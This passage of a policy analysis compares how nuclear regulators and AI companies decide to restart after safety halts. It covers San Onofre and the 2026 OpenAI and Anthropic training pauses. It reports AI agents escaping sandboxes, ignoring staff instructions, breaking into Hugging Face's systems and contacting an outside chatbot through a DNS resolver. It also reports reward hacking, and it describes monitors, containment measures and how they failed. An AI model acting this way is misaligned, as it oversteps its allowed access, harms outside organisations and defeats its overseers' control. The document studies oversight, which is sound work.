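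The NRC issued a confirmatory action letter in March 2012, and Edison submitted its plan for unit 2 that October. It had plugged about 3% of the tubes, including some sound ones in the positions where unit 3's tubes had worn most. Edison proposed to run the reactor at no more than 70% power, because the steam would then contain more water, which would damp the vibration. It would shut the reactor down within 150 days of operation to inspect every tube. The plan did not include repairs to the underlying design.

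This was a cause-specific remedy that used an operating limit instead of a repair. It was a reasonable precaution if Edison had correctly identified the cause. The calculations supported the plan, but there was no experience with this kind of vibration in an operating plant to check them against. The inspection after 150 days was partly a test of the theory.

### Repair or licence amendment?

Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the NRC could not approve this plan simply by closing the confirmatory action letter, because Edison was asking to change its licence. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people whose interests a licence amendment may affect can request a hearing. The confirmatory action process offered no such right, although the NRC held public meetings.

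In November 2012 the NRC's five commissioners referred the question to an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, a panel of three judges independent of the agency's staff. Edison and the staff wanted the judges to consider only the four-page letter from March. They argued that closing the letter would permit a restart without amending the license, and that the staff could handle any amendment separately. Edison also warned that a ruling against it would discourage other operators from agreeing to such letters.

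Earlier court decisions gave Edison some support. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that the NRC had not amended a licence when it let a reactor at Three Mile Island restart under agreed restrictions. The operator could follow those restrictions and still comply with its licence. The test was whether the NRC had given an operator greater authority or altered the terms of its licence. Edison wanted to run its reactor at lower power than its licence allowed.

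The judges nevertheless ruled for Friends of the Earth on May 13, 2013. In its Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2013), the board looked at the whole process that would lead to a restart and gave three independent reasons:

- The licence required the tubes to stay intact over the full range of normal operation, up to 100% power, and Edison's plan covered only 70%.
- The safety analysis behind the licence assumed that this kind of vibration would not happen, so it did not cover the new generators.
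- Running the reactor to check an unproven theory was a test that itself required an amendment.

By then Edison had applied for an amendment that would limit the reactor to 70% power for one operating cycle. That dealt with the first reason but not the other two. The board thought the restart needed a rigorous licensing review, including a new analysis of the tubes.

The second reason exposed a weakness in the case for a narrow remedy, which relies on the earlier approval. Edison had installed the generators without an amendment for their new design, and unit 3 had shown that an important assumption in the original safety analysis no longer held, so there was little earlier approval of the tubes' behaviour to rely on.

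An amendment would still have required much less than full relicensing, because Edison would have had to justify only the steam generators and the new operating limits. The board decided which process the NRC had to follow, and that process gave opponents a chance to question Edison's evidence before a restart. The board did not find that running unit 2 at 70% would be dangerous.

### Why Edison closed the plant

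On June 7, 25 days after the ruling, Edison announced that it would retire both reactors. In a statement included in ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Southern California Edison Announces Plans to Retire San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station* (2013), the company said that further proceedings and appeals could delay a decision on unit 2 by more than a year, during which it would have to keep the plant ready and buy replacement electricity.

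The timing mattered because the restart was already barely worthwhile. Edison had no plans to run unit 3 again, so at first it could expect only 70% of one reactor's output, about a third of what the two had produced together. Executives said that restarting unit 2 had once been the cheapest option but would no longer be by the end of 2013 (Davis, 2013, *SONGS to retire, decommission*). They had considered buying new steam generators but could not recover the cost before the licence expired in 2022.

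Ted Craver, who ran Edison's parent company, called the ruling the "definitive" event. He had an interest in blaming the regulatory process, since the company still had to settle how its customers and shareholders would split the bill. But Friends of the Earth (2013), which opposed the plant, also linked the closure to the ruling. The faulty generators had made the plant vulnerable, and the prospect of a longer review seems to have determined when, and perhaps whether, Edison closed the plant.

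A restart standard can therefore determine the outcome even if the operator never fails it. Edison might have proved at a hearing that its plan was safe, but winning in late 2014 would have been worth little to a company that needed an answer by the end of 2013. Because Edison withdrew, nobody found out whether its engineers were right about running at 70% power.

Edison expected the closure to bring an immediate pre-tax charge of $450 million to $650 million and planned to cut the workforce from about 1,500 to 400. A 2014 settlement made California's electricity customers responsible for $3.3 billion of the $4.7 billion total, according to *CPUC Argues SONGS Settlement Lawsuit is Moot* (Herchenroeder, 2017). That total includes far more than the costs of the board's ruling, because the plant had failed equipment and would have had to close eventually.

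### The Commission vacates the ruling

A week after Edison's announcement, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to vacate the ruling, which would cancel its legal effect, because there was no longer a restart to argue about. Friends of the Earth and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, objected that the decision contained principles that could matter at other plants. The states of New York and Vermont supported them.

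On December 5, 2013, the Commission vacated the board's decision, as the staff had requested. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2013) explained that this was its usual practice when a dispute ended before an appeal could be heard. The Commission neither approved nor rejected the board's reasoning. Future litigants could still cite the decision as an argument, but it would not have bound other boards even if the Commission had let it stand.

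Allison Macfarlane, the Commission's chairman, agreed that the dispute was over but questioned whether the agency should vacate such rulings so routinely. She worried that people would think the Commission had rejected the ruling without properly reviewing it. She also doubted that vacating it would remove the confusion the staff had complained about.

The commissioners never settled how much an operator can change under a confirmatory action letter before it needs a license amendment. Another operator with an unfamiliar fault could still begin with what looks like a limited repair, spend months answering the staff's questions, and then learn that it also needs a licensing review. Edison had received more than 70 such questions before the board ruled.

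## The 2026 pauses in AI training at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the drug and reactor cases, a government agency could keep the activity stopped until the operator satisfied the agency. OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their AI work voluntarily in 2026, and each company decided for itself what evidence it needed before resuming.

Most of these halts involved *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Both companies train and test agents in *sandboxes*, computing environments meant to keep a model's actions from affecting other systems.

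| Company | What stopped | Trigger | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | Unwanted actions during that use | Several weeks before July 20 |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity evaluations | Service outage on July 4 | By July 8 |
| OpenAI | RL training on models intended for release | Hugging Face incident, discovered July 19–20 | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical capability | August 28 |
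| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | Incident on September 20 | October 1 |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL training | Incidents reported July 30 and August 4 | Mostly by August 31 |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident | Planned for January 2027 |

### OpenAI restores a long-running model

The first of these halts involved an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it kept trying when it met an obstacle, while earlier models had given up. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to an internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them publicly. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then posted the results publicly.

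OpenAI's usual evaluations had not caught this kind of behaviour, so the company withdrew access and built new evaluations from the failures it had seen. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added monitoring that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something a user would never approve.

OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of use.

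This was a cause-specific remedy, and most of the evidence for it came from known failures. OpenAI did not say what share of the bad actions the monitoring caught, or what share would have been enough. Its rating of some misses as low severity is also debatable. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

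### A repair in July that did not hold

A more serious problem had begun in May. OpenAI was training several research models with RL, and in many of the environments it had not given agents access to the internet or to each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents found ways to get both. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not know how significant it was.

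On July 4 the agents' heavy activity knocked out an internal software service. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 8 agents were back on the internet and leaving each other messages again. Over the next few days they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to the evaluation they were taking. OpenAI found the intrusion after a security alert on July 19 and disclosed its involvement two days later.

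The early July repair was a very narrow cause-specific remedy. The security team got a crashed service running again. An extent-of-condition review would have involved checking where else agents were getting past their restrictions, and the team that saw the activity in May might have been able to say.

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model the day before it disclosed the intrusion. The monitoring in that account covered staff use of one model. OpenAI had not extended it to the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident, so even a sound fix for internal use would have left a similar danger elsewhere.

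### Two triggers in August

After discovering the intrusion, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited form of code execution, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume. It also quarantined the research model most responsible and paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

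Then, on August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. For that reason it paused any work on the model that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. A White House official said OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

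Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI had two separate reasons to hold back training. On August 18 the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency (Fortune, 2026). The claim is plausible, because many of the same controls would help with both problems, but this overlap makes it hard to tell which deficiency was supposed to be corrected before each restart.

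OpenAI's new controls were broad. It designed them so that a single breach would not be enough to let a model reach the internet. It also required monitoring of all RL training and evaluations that involve tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Automated systems check a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions, and alert staff to anything worrying. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

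OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold after the two-week pause ended. Meanwhile, it ran smaller-scale training and evaluations to check its models' behavior and test the safeguards. It restarted the large run, meant for future versions of Astra, on August 28. Four days later, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

The August restart was close to an extent-of-condition review. OpenAI changed the rules for all its most capable agents, including those that had not misbehaved, and looked for causes in both its model training and its network security. The restart fell short of full relicensing because OpenAI had no complete standard for training runs. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, so its main safety rules were changing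 while the run was stopped.

### What the evidence covered

The evidence most directly relevant to the Hugging Face incident came from a test modelled on it. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation the agents had been attempting and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately. Sol was a fair comparison because some Sol agents had taken part in the incident.

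A fall from 56% to zero is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran. A result of zero in 300 tests would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%, at 95% confidence. A model attempts far more than 300 tasks during a large RL run, so even a much lower rate could produce some attacks. A model might also recognise a test and behave better than usual. The test measured Astra as it was in August, but the large run was meant to train it further and so change its behaviour.

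OpenAI also checked its monitoring against records of the incident. It concluded that the current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but investigators had used the incident to improve monitoring of the behaviours involved, so the system may do less well against a kind of misconduct nobody has seen yet.

Other work addressed why the agents had misbehaved. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Agents that could not find a legitimate solution rarely gave up. OpenAI responded by rewarding models for reporting broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

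METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that evaluate AI safety, investigated the models' alignment and published a report on August 26. Redwood attributed the behaviour to the pursuit of high scores rather than a longer-term scheme, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. That diagnosis affects how far a restart test can be trusted. If a model cheats because training rewarded it for cheating, better training may solve the problem. But a model with a longer-term plan could behave well during the test and misbehave later, so a result like Astra's would be much less reassuring.

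Further testing strengthened the original concern behind the capability trigger. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark in which models build attacks from known software flaws. In a newer version of the test, it also found and used two unreported flaws. The case for resuming work on Astra therefore had to rest on the safeguards around it.

Much of the evidence OpenAI published on September 1 concerned misuse by customers. In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers. These safeguards addressed risks well beyond those in the Hugging Face incident, in which no human had directed the agents to attack the company. They were good reasons to think Astra was safer to release, but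 they were less relevant to whether OpenAI could safely continue training, because a training run can go wrong without a malicious customer.

### The incident of September 20

On September 20, twenty-three days after the large run restarted, another OpenAI model escaped from a restricted training environment. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report, states that the model contacted another company's chatbot. The mechanism for stopping the model also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

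OpenAI announced a new training pause the following weekend. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) connected the pause with that disclosure, but TechSpot reported that OpenAI's incident report linked it to the September 20 escape. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to have to pause again.

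Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient. OpenAI had reduced the number of connections through which a model in training might reach the internet, but had kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. In August it had set out to ensure that a single breach would never be enough for a model to escape, but in September both the barrier and the means of stopping the model failed.

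The incident does not contradict Astra's result in the test modelled on Hugging Face, because the reports describe a research model rather than Astra. That model may not have come from the run that restarted on August 28. But OpenAI was training more than one model, and Astra's good behaviour was little evidence of how the others would behave. OpenAI had to rely more on containment and monitoring for those models.

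The August work may still have reduced the harm. Agents first gained unintended internet access in late May, but OpenAI did not uncover the full problem until July 20, after the agents had broken into another company's systems. In September, OpenAI discovered the escape within six days, and the reported consequences were minor. The difference could be due to better monitoring or to luck.

In August, however, as in the failed repair in early July, OpenAI closed the containment openings it knew about and restarted, and a model then found another one. At Davis-Besse, the wider search found two more serious faults before the plant restarted. OpenAI's August search also went beyond the original failure, but it missed at least one fault of the kind it was looking for.

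### The restart on October 1

OpenAI resumed training on October 1, less than a week after announcing the pause, and explained the decision on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The main change, simpler than the August controls, was a ban on internet access during frontier training. With the ban in place, the company resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Сизов reports that training will stay offline until OpenAI is confident it has adequate safeguards for going back online.

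OpenAI also used a great deal of computing power to have its strongest models attack the new training environments. They found weaknesses in individual sandboxes, in the barrier to the internet and in the separation between tasks. This was a better way to search for similar faults than waiting for a model in training to find them. It was still an extent-of-condition review, because OpenAI was looking for more ways out of the sandbox, not reassessing every serious risk from its training.

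Keeping training offline resembles Southern California Edison's plan to run San Onofre at 70% power, since both limit operation without repairing the underlying fault. Unlike Edison's plan, OpenAI's limit can work without a correct diagnosis, because a model with no connection cannot reach the internet whatever its reasons for trying. But it requires complete isolation, and OpenAI had been wrong about that twice since July. It also does nothing about a model's tendency to break rules when it gets stuck, which could cause trouble once the model is connected to other systems.

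OpenAI published its proposal for safety documentation on September 28, three days before the restart. It may have written such a document for its own run, but outsiders did not get an explanation until 22 days after the restart.

### Anthropic's reviews before and after July

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two smaller interventions that Anthropic had already made in 2026. In February, the company noticed signs of reward hacking in a training run for its model Claude Mythos Preview. It discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had encouraged the behaviour and continued from an earlier copy of the model. This was a quick cause-specific remedy, and it worked partly because Anthropic could undo the fault's effects.

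The second intervention, in April, went much further. Anthropic was creating RL environments, the sets of tasks and scoring rules used in training, faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained models on their own written reasoning, which might teach them to hide their thinking. It froze all changes to the environments for about a month, and during that time found problems in more than 10% of those it was using. It introduced a common specification, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before using it in training again.

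This was the closest either company came to full relicensing, because Anthropic applied a new standard to a whole category of its work, including environments that had caused no known trouble. But the freeze covered changes to environments rather than training itself, and the standard dealt with only one part of training. Reviewers also sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for too long.

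OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to search its own evaluation records. On July 30 Anthropic reported three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The tests ran in an outside company's environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately allowed internet access.

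Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. The company told Axios that it wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). By August 31 most RL training had resumed, but some high-risk environments remained paused until staff could review them or update the monitoring.

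Anthropic's new monitor blocks apparent escape attempts before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company adapted the version used in RL training to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it, because a model that learned to hide from the monitor would make later restart tests less reliable. It also asked outside testers to check their sandboxes before each evaluation and make sure every task had a solution.

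These measures began as a cause-specific remedy for faulty evaluations, but Anthropic also applied them to its own training. In September, Anthropic described a search for similar cases. An automated scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found four incidents, one more than Anthropic had reported in July, and no others of similar or greater severity. This extent-of-condition review was very broad, but it relied on Claude to judge the conduct of Claude models.

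Anthropic also investigated a possible root cause by training a model on 80 real RL environments in which it could cheat. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several publicly available Claude models, did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour, but it does not establish what caused the July incidents. Anthropic says cheating in training was not the only cause.

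Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR, but most of its paused training resumed before the review took place. METR could still find mistakes that would change how Anthropic handled the next halt.

### A delay without an incident

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data, before reinforcement learning. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks and give Anthropic time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. More than 100 technical staff would move from frontier development to other work, including alignment.

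Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted by Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory. It is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

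Neither restart standard fits this delay well, because there is no trigger to remedy and pretraining of the new model had not begun. Security and alignment matter to all of Anthropic's work, so the test could be as broad as full relicensing. But the standard is incomplete because it is unclear how much improvement would count as satisfactory, and the company could begin in January after either a major or a modest advance.

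Acting before an incident lets engineers fix general weaknesses without also having to investigate an accident. The delay also appears to have done Anthropic little harm with investors. Its shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Growing criticism from AI safety advocates had also given the company a reputational reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the company's actions as first steps towards principles he wants in legislation, but he still opposes a general pause in AI development.

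### The unpublished restart standard

OpenAI described many of its safeguards in 2026, but it did not publish in advance what would be enough to restart training. The main criticism of the Preparedness Framework's rule for ending a Critical halt is that it is circular. Development can resume when the safeguards are adequate, but OpenAI decides what "adequate" means and whether its safeguards meet that standard.

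The same problem affected the August restart. OpenAI said it needed stronger evidence of alignment and higher security standards for the large run, but it did not publish a pass mark for either. It released the result of the test modelled on Hugging Face four days after the run had restarted. If Astra had attempted an attack in 2% of those tests, nobody outside the company could have known whether that was a failure.

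By contrast, an FDA hold letter lists the deficiencies to address, so the sponsor knows them before replying. The NRC published its checklist for Davis-Besse more than 18 months before the plant restarted. The agency could still revise the list, so a restart standard can be published early and changed later.

OpenAI has a partial defence. Some of these failures were new, so there may have been no sensible criteria to publish in July, and detailed descriptions of its security could help an attacker. The company published a technical report on the Hugging Face incident, and it says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. But it could have announced how often a model is allowed to fail a test without revealing how its network is built.

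Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, objected to how both companies were making these decisions. In early September, less than three weeks before OpenAI's next containment failure, he told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. He also said that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

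Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It describes its pauses as one company's decisions to put safety ahead of speed, and it wants government and industry to agree on a lawful, verifiable way to slow the whole field. Without such an agreement, a company that sets a demanding test for restarting risks losing customers to a competitor with an easier one.

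## Speed, thoroughness and gaming across the cases

The table runs roughly from the narrowest restart tests to the broadest.

| Case | Trigger | Standard | Length of halt | Found beyond the trigger | Known gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP-A501 trial, 2025 | Patient's death | Cause-specific remedy | 3 months | Nothing announced | None known |
| OpenAI evaluations, July 2026 | Service outage | Cause-specific remedy | 4 days at most | Nothing; agents soon got online again | None known |
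| San Onofre 2 | Worn tubes in unit 3 | Cause-specific remedy (proposed) | 16 months, then closure | Safety analysis did not cover the new generators | None known |
| Ohi 3 and 4, first restart | Accident at Fukushima | Cause-specific remedy | 12 to 16 months | Higher tsunami estimate, which ministers did not use | Disputed choice of criteria |
| Davis-Besse | Corroded reactor head | Extent-of-condition review | 25 months | Faults in the emergency sump and pumps | None known, but early cause analyses were too narrow |
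| OpenAI's largest RL run, August 2026 | Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible Critical capability | Extent-of-condition review | About 6 weeks at most | Problems in training tasks, but not the gap behind the September escape | None known |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | Another model's escape | Extent-of-condition review | Under a week | More sandbox weaknesses and a flaw in outside software | None known |
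| Anthropic's RL environments, April 2026 | Too little checking of new environments | New standard for one category of work | About a month | Problems in over 10% of environments in use | None known |
| Ohi 3 and 4, second restart | New national rules | Full relicensing | About 4.5 years | A larger possible earthquake | None known |
| Tsuruga 2 | Signs of leaking fuel | Full relicensing | Since 2011 | A possible active fault | Rewritten drilling records (company denied intent) |
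| Hamaoka 3 and 4 | Government request after Fukushima | Full relicensing | Since 2011 | False earthquake data, which a whistleblower exposed | At least 208 improper assessments |

The outside software was Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. Reuters reported that OpenAI found the flaw while its agents were attacking its own defences, and that attackers could have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems.

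### Limits of the comparison

"None known" is weak evidence that nobody gamed a test. The NRA noticed the changes at Tsuruga because it still had an earlier version of the records, and it learned about Hamaoka from a tip. Letters between the FDA and drug companies are mostly private, so a company that got a hold lifted by gaming the process would probably leave no public trace.

Halts under narrow tests were generally shorter, but their length varied widely. Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, examined 39 holds on cancer drugs that became public between 2016 and 2021. Holds over toxicity took a median of 74 days to resolve, against 108 days for those over manufacturing. This may be because a company can lower a dose by rewriting the protocol, while fixing a manufacturing problem may require making and testing a new batch. According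 to Clinical Leader (2024), some holds on cell and gene therapies lasted more than 19 months, closer to Davis-Besse's 25 months than to the length of a typical hold. Under Japan's complete standard, the time from application to permit ranged from 13 to 145 months. An operator therefore cannot predict how long its halt will last from the standard alone.

Regulators used narrow tests where a mistake would harm a few people and broad ones where it could contaminate a region, so the cases differ in more than the standard applied. The misconduct at Hamaoka might have resulted from the breadth of the standard, the money at stake or the long wait, and a single case is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Even at Ohi, where the same reactors restarted under both standards, the regulator and the law also changed between the restarts.

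The better-known cases are also unlikely to be typical. People wrote a lot about Davis-Besse partly because the review found so much. A two-year review that found nothing would have attracted less attention, so the wide reviews in the table probably found more than such reviews usually do.

A halt can also cover several products while the restart test stays narrow. In January 2026 the FDA placed clinical holds on two Regenxbio gene therapies, RGX-111 and RGX-121, after a participant who had received RGX-111 developed a tumour in the central nervous system (BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*). Under the agency's usual restart rule, the sponsor still has to resolve only the deficiencies cited for each therapy.

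The pump flaw at Davis-Besse shows that a wide review can find a serious hidden fault. A regulator cannot tell from this one case how often that happens, or how much delay the chance of finding such a fault justifies.

### When a wider review pays

A simple model can at least identify what the answer depends on. Suppose the operator has already corrected the fault that caused the halt, and the regulator is deciding whether to require a wider review before the restart. The model uses six quantities:

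- *r* is the expected number of other serious flaws;
- *h* is the chance that each flaw, if it stays in place, causes an accident;
- *d* is the share of those flaws that the wider review finds and the operator then fixes;
- *L* is the loss from each accident;
- *c* is the cost of the halt per month;
- *T* is the number of extra months the wider review takes.

On average the review finds *r × d* flaws. Multiplying by *h* gives the number of accidents it prevents, and multiplying by *L* gives the loss it avoids. The delay costs *c × T*. A wider review is therefore worth its cost when:

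*r × h × d × L > c × T*

In an invented example, *r* is 2, *h* is 0.05 and *c* is $50 million. The remaining flaws would then cause 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 accidents on average.

Suppose an extent-of-condition review finds 30% of the flaws (*d* = 0.3) and adds 12 months. It prevents 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 accidents and costs 12 × $50 million = $600 million. If an accident would cost less than $600 million / 0.03 = $20 billion, the operator should restart after the cause-specific remedy.

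Full relicensing finds 60% of the flaws (*d* = 0.6) but adds 60 months. It prevents 0.06 accidents and costs $3 billion. Compared with the extent-of-condition review, it prevents another 0.03 accidents for another $2.4 billion, so it is the better choice only if an accident would cost more than $80 billion. Moving up to the extent-of-condition review also prevents 0.03 accidents, but it costs a quarter as much because it adds 12 months instead of 48.

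| Loss per accident | Net benefit of extent-of-condition review | Net benefit of full relicensing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | −$0.3 billion | −$2.4 billion | Cause-specific remedy |
| $50 billion | $0.9 billion | $0 | Extent-of-condition review |
| $100 billion | $2.4 billion | $3.0 billion | Full relicensing |

Comparing only full relicensing and a cause-specific remedy can miss a better option. In the middle row, where an accident would cost $50 billion, the two come out equal, and the extent-of-condition review is better than either by $900 million.

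### How far to trust the numbers

The invented monthly cost is realistic for a reactor. The rough estimate of extra fuel costs at Ohi comes to 5 billion yen a month per unit, or $50 million at 100 yen to the dollar. Davis-Besse's $605 million, which includes repairs, averages about $24 million a month.

The value of *h* is much harder to defend. Once Davis-Besse had a sound head, the NRC estimated the risk from the sump fault at up to several in 100,000. If that means 5 in 100,000 a year and the reactor runs for another 20 years, the total chance of core damage is about 0.001. With that value for *h*, the two break-even points rise fifty-fold, to $1 trillion and $4 trillion, and a wider review looks like a waste of money.

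But a similar calculation in 2001 would presumably also have given the reactor head a very low risk of failure, even though acid had been eating through it for years. Risk estimates assume that parts are in roughly the condition the records describe. If the trigger shows that the records or inspections are unreliable, a regulator has good reason to use a higher *h* than the calculation gives.

The trigger is also evidence about *r*. An isolated bad casting hardly changes the estimate, but a cavity that managers overlooked for years should raise it considerably. If *r* were 8 instead of 2, the break-even points would fall to $5 billion and $20 billion. A regulator can learn more about *r* by starting with a limited search and widening it if serious faults turn up. The NRC could do this at Davis-Besse because it was free to revise the restart checklist.

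The model also treats flaws as independent, but two flaws can be much more dangerous together. At Davis-Besse, fixing either the head or the sump reduced the danger from the other, so the value of finding both flaws was not the sum of the values of finding each alone.

Ordinary oversight might find some flaws later without a longer halt. The NRC, for example, was already studying blocked sumps elsewhere. Only flaws that would otherwise have stayed hidden should therefore count fully towards *d*. Some of the work can wait until after the restart, as it did with Japan's backup facilities. This shortens the halt but leaves people exposed to any flaw that reviewers have not yet found.

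Treating the monthly cost as constant is another simplification. Long halts can weaken operators' skills, and expensive electricity can cause deaths, so *c* should include more than lost revenue. At San Onofre, the prospect of another year's delay helped persuade Edison to close the plant, after which the cost no longer depended on the number of months.

The company and the public may also put very different values on a month of delay. In the study by Snyder and colleagues, toxicity holds reduced the market value of small and medium-sized biotechnology companies by a median of 15%, but the median for large drug companies was zero. A small company therefore has much more reason to hurry, even if the risk to patients is the same.

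Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Losing ground to a rival hurts Anthropic, but part of that loss is the rival's gain, so a regulator should not count all of it as a loss to society.

Finally, gaming reduces *d*. If false or misleading evidence lowers the share of flaws that full relicensing finds from 60% to 45%, its break-even point against the extent-of-condition review rises from $80 billion to $160 billion. At 30%, full relicensing finds no more flaws than that review, so it is never the better choice.

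### Gaming a narrow test

Restart cases are too few and too varied to study gaming closely, but England's National Health Service (NHS) offers a larger sample. From 2001 the government rated NHS organisations on about 50 kinds of targets and published the results. Managers whose organisations did badly risked losing their jobs. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) examined how hospitals and ambulance services responded.

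"What's Measured Is What Matters" argues that when an organisation reports meeting a target, its overseers cannot distinguish four possibilities. The organisation may be doing well at everything, it may have neglected whatever nobody measures, it may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or it may have missed the target and changed the data. A regulator reviewing a restart application has much the same problem.

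A narrow test is easiest to game through its definition. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but the definition of such an emergency was unclear. Some services put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in this category, and others put in more than 50%. A cause-specific remedy has the same weakness if the operator describes the cause, because that description determines how much the operator has to fix before restarting.

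The escape of an OpenAI model in September shows how much people can honestly disagree about a cause. Kahn explains that the model could reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. One could define the fault as access to that resolver, or as access to any internal service that passes messages outside. The broader definition requires a much larger repair. OpenAI made its restart conditional on closing the gap and doing more attack testing. Its eventual internet ban fits the broader definition.

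The FDA limits this kind of gaming by writing the list of deficiencies itself. A sponsor can still influence the list through the evidence it supplies, but it cannot leave out an awkward item. At Davis-Besse, the NRC let FirstEnergy do the analysis but rejected it until it was broad enough, which took longer.

A manager can also choose a fix that meets the test without solving the problem. NHS hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. Others left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within the four-hour limit for emergency departments. This shortened the recorded waiting time but kept the ambulances from answering other calls.

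An operator could do something similar after a halt. If a plant stopped because an alarm kept sounding, for example, the operator could make the alarm less sensitive. OpenAI's tests of its monitoring on known failures carried a related risk, even without bad intent.

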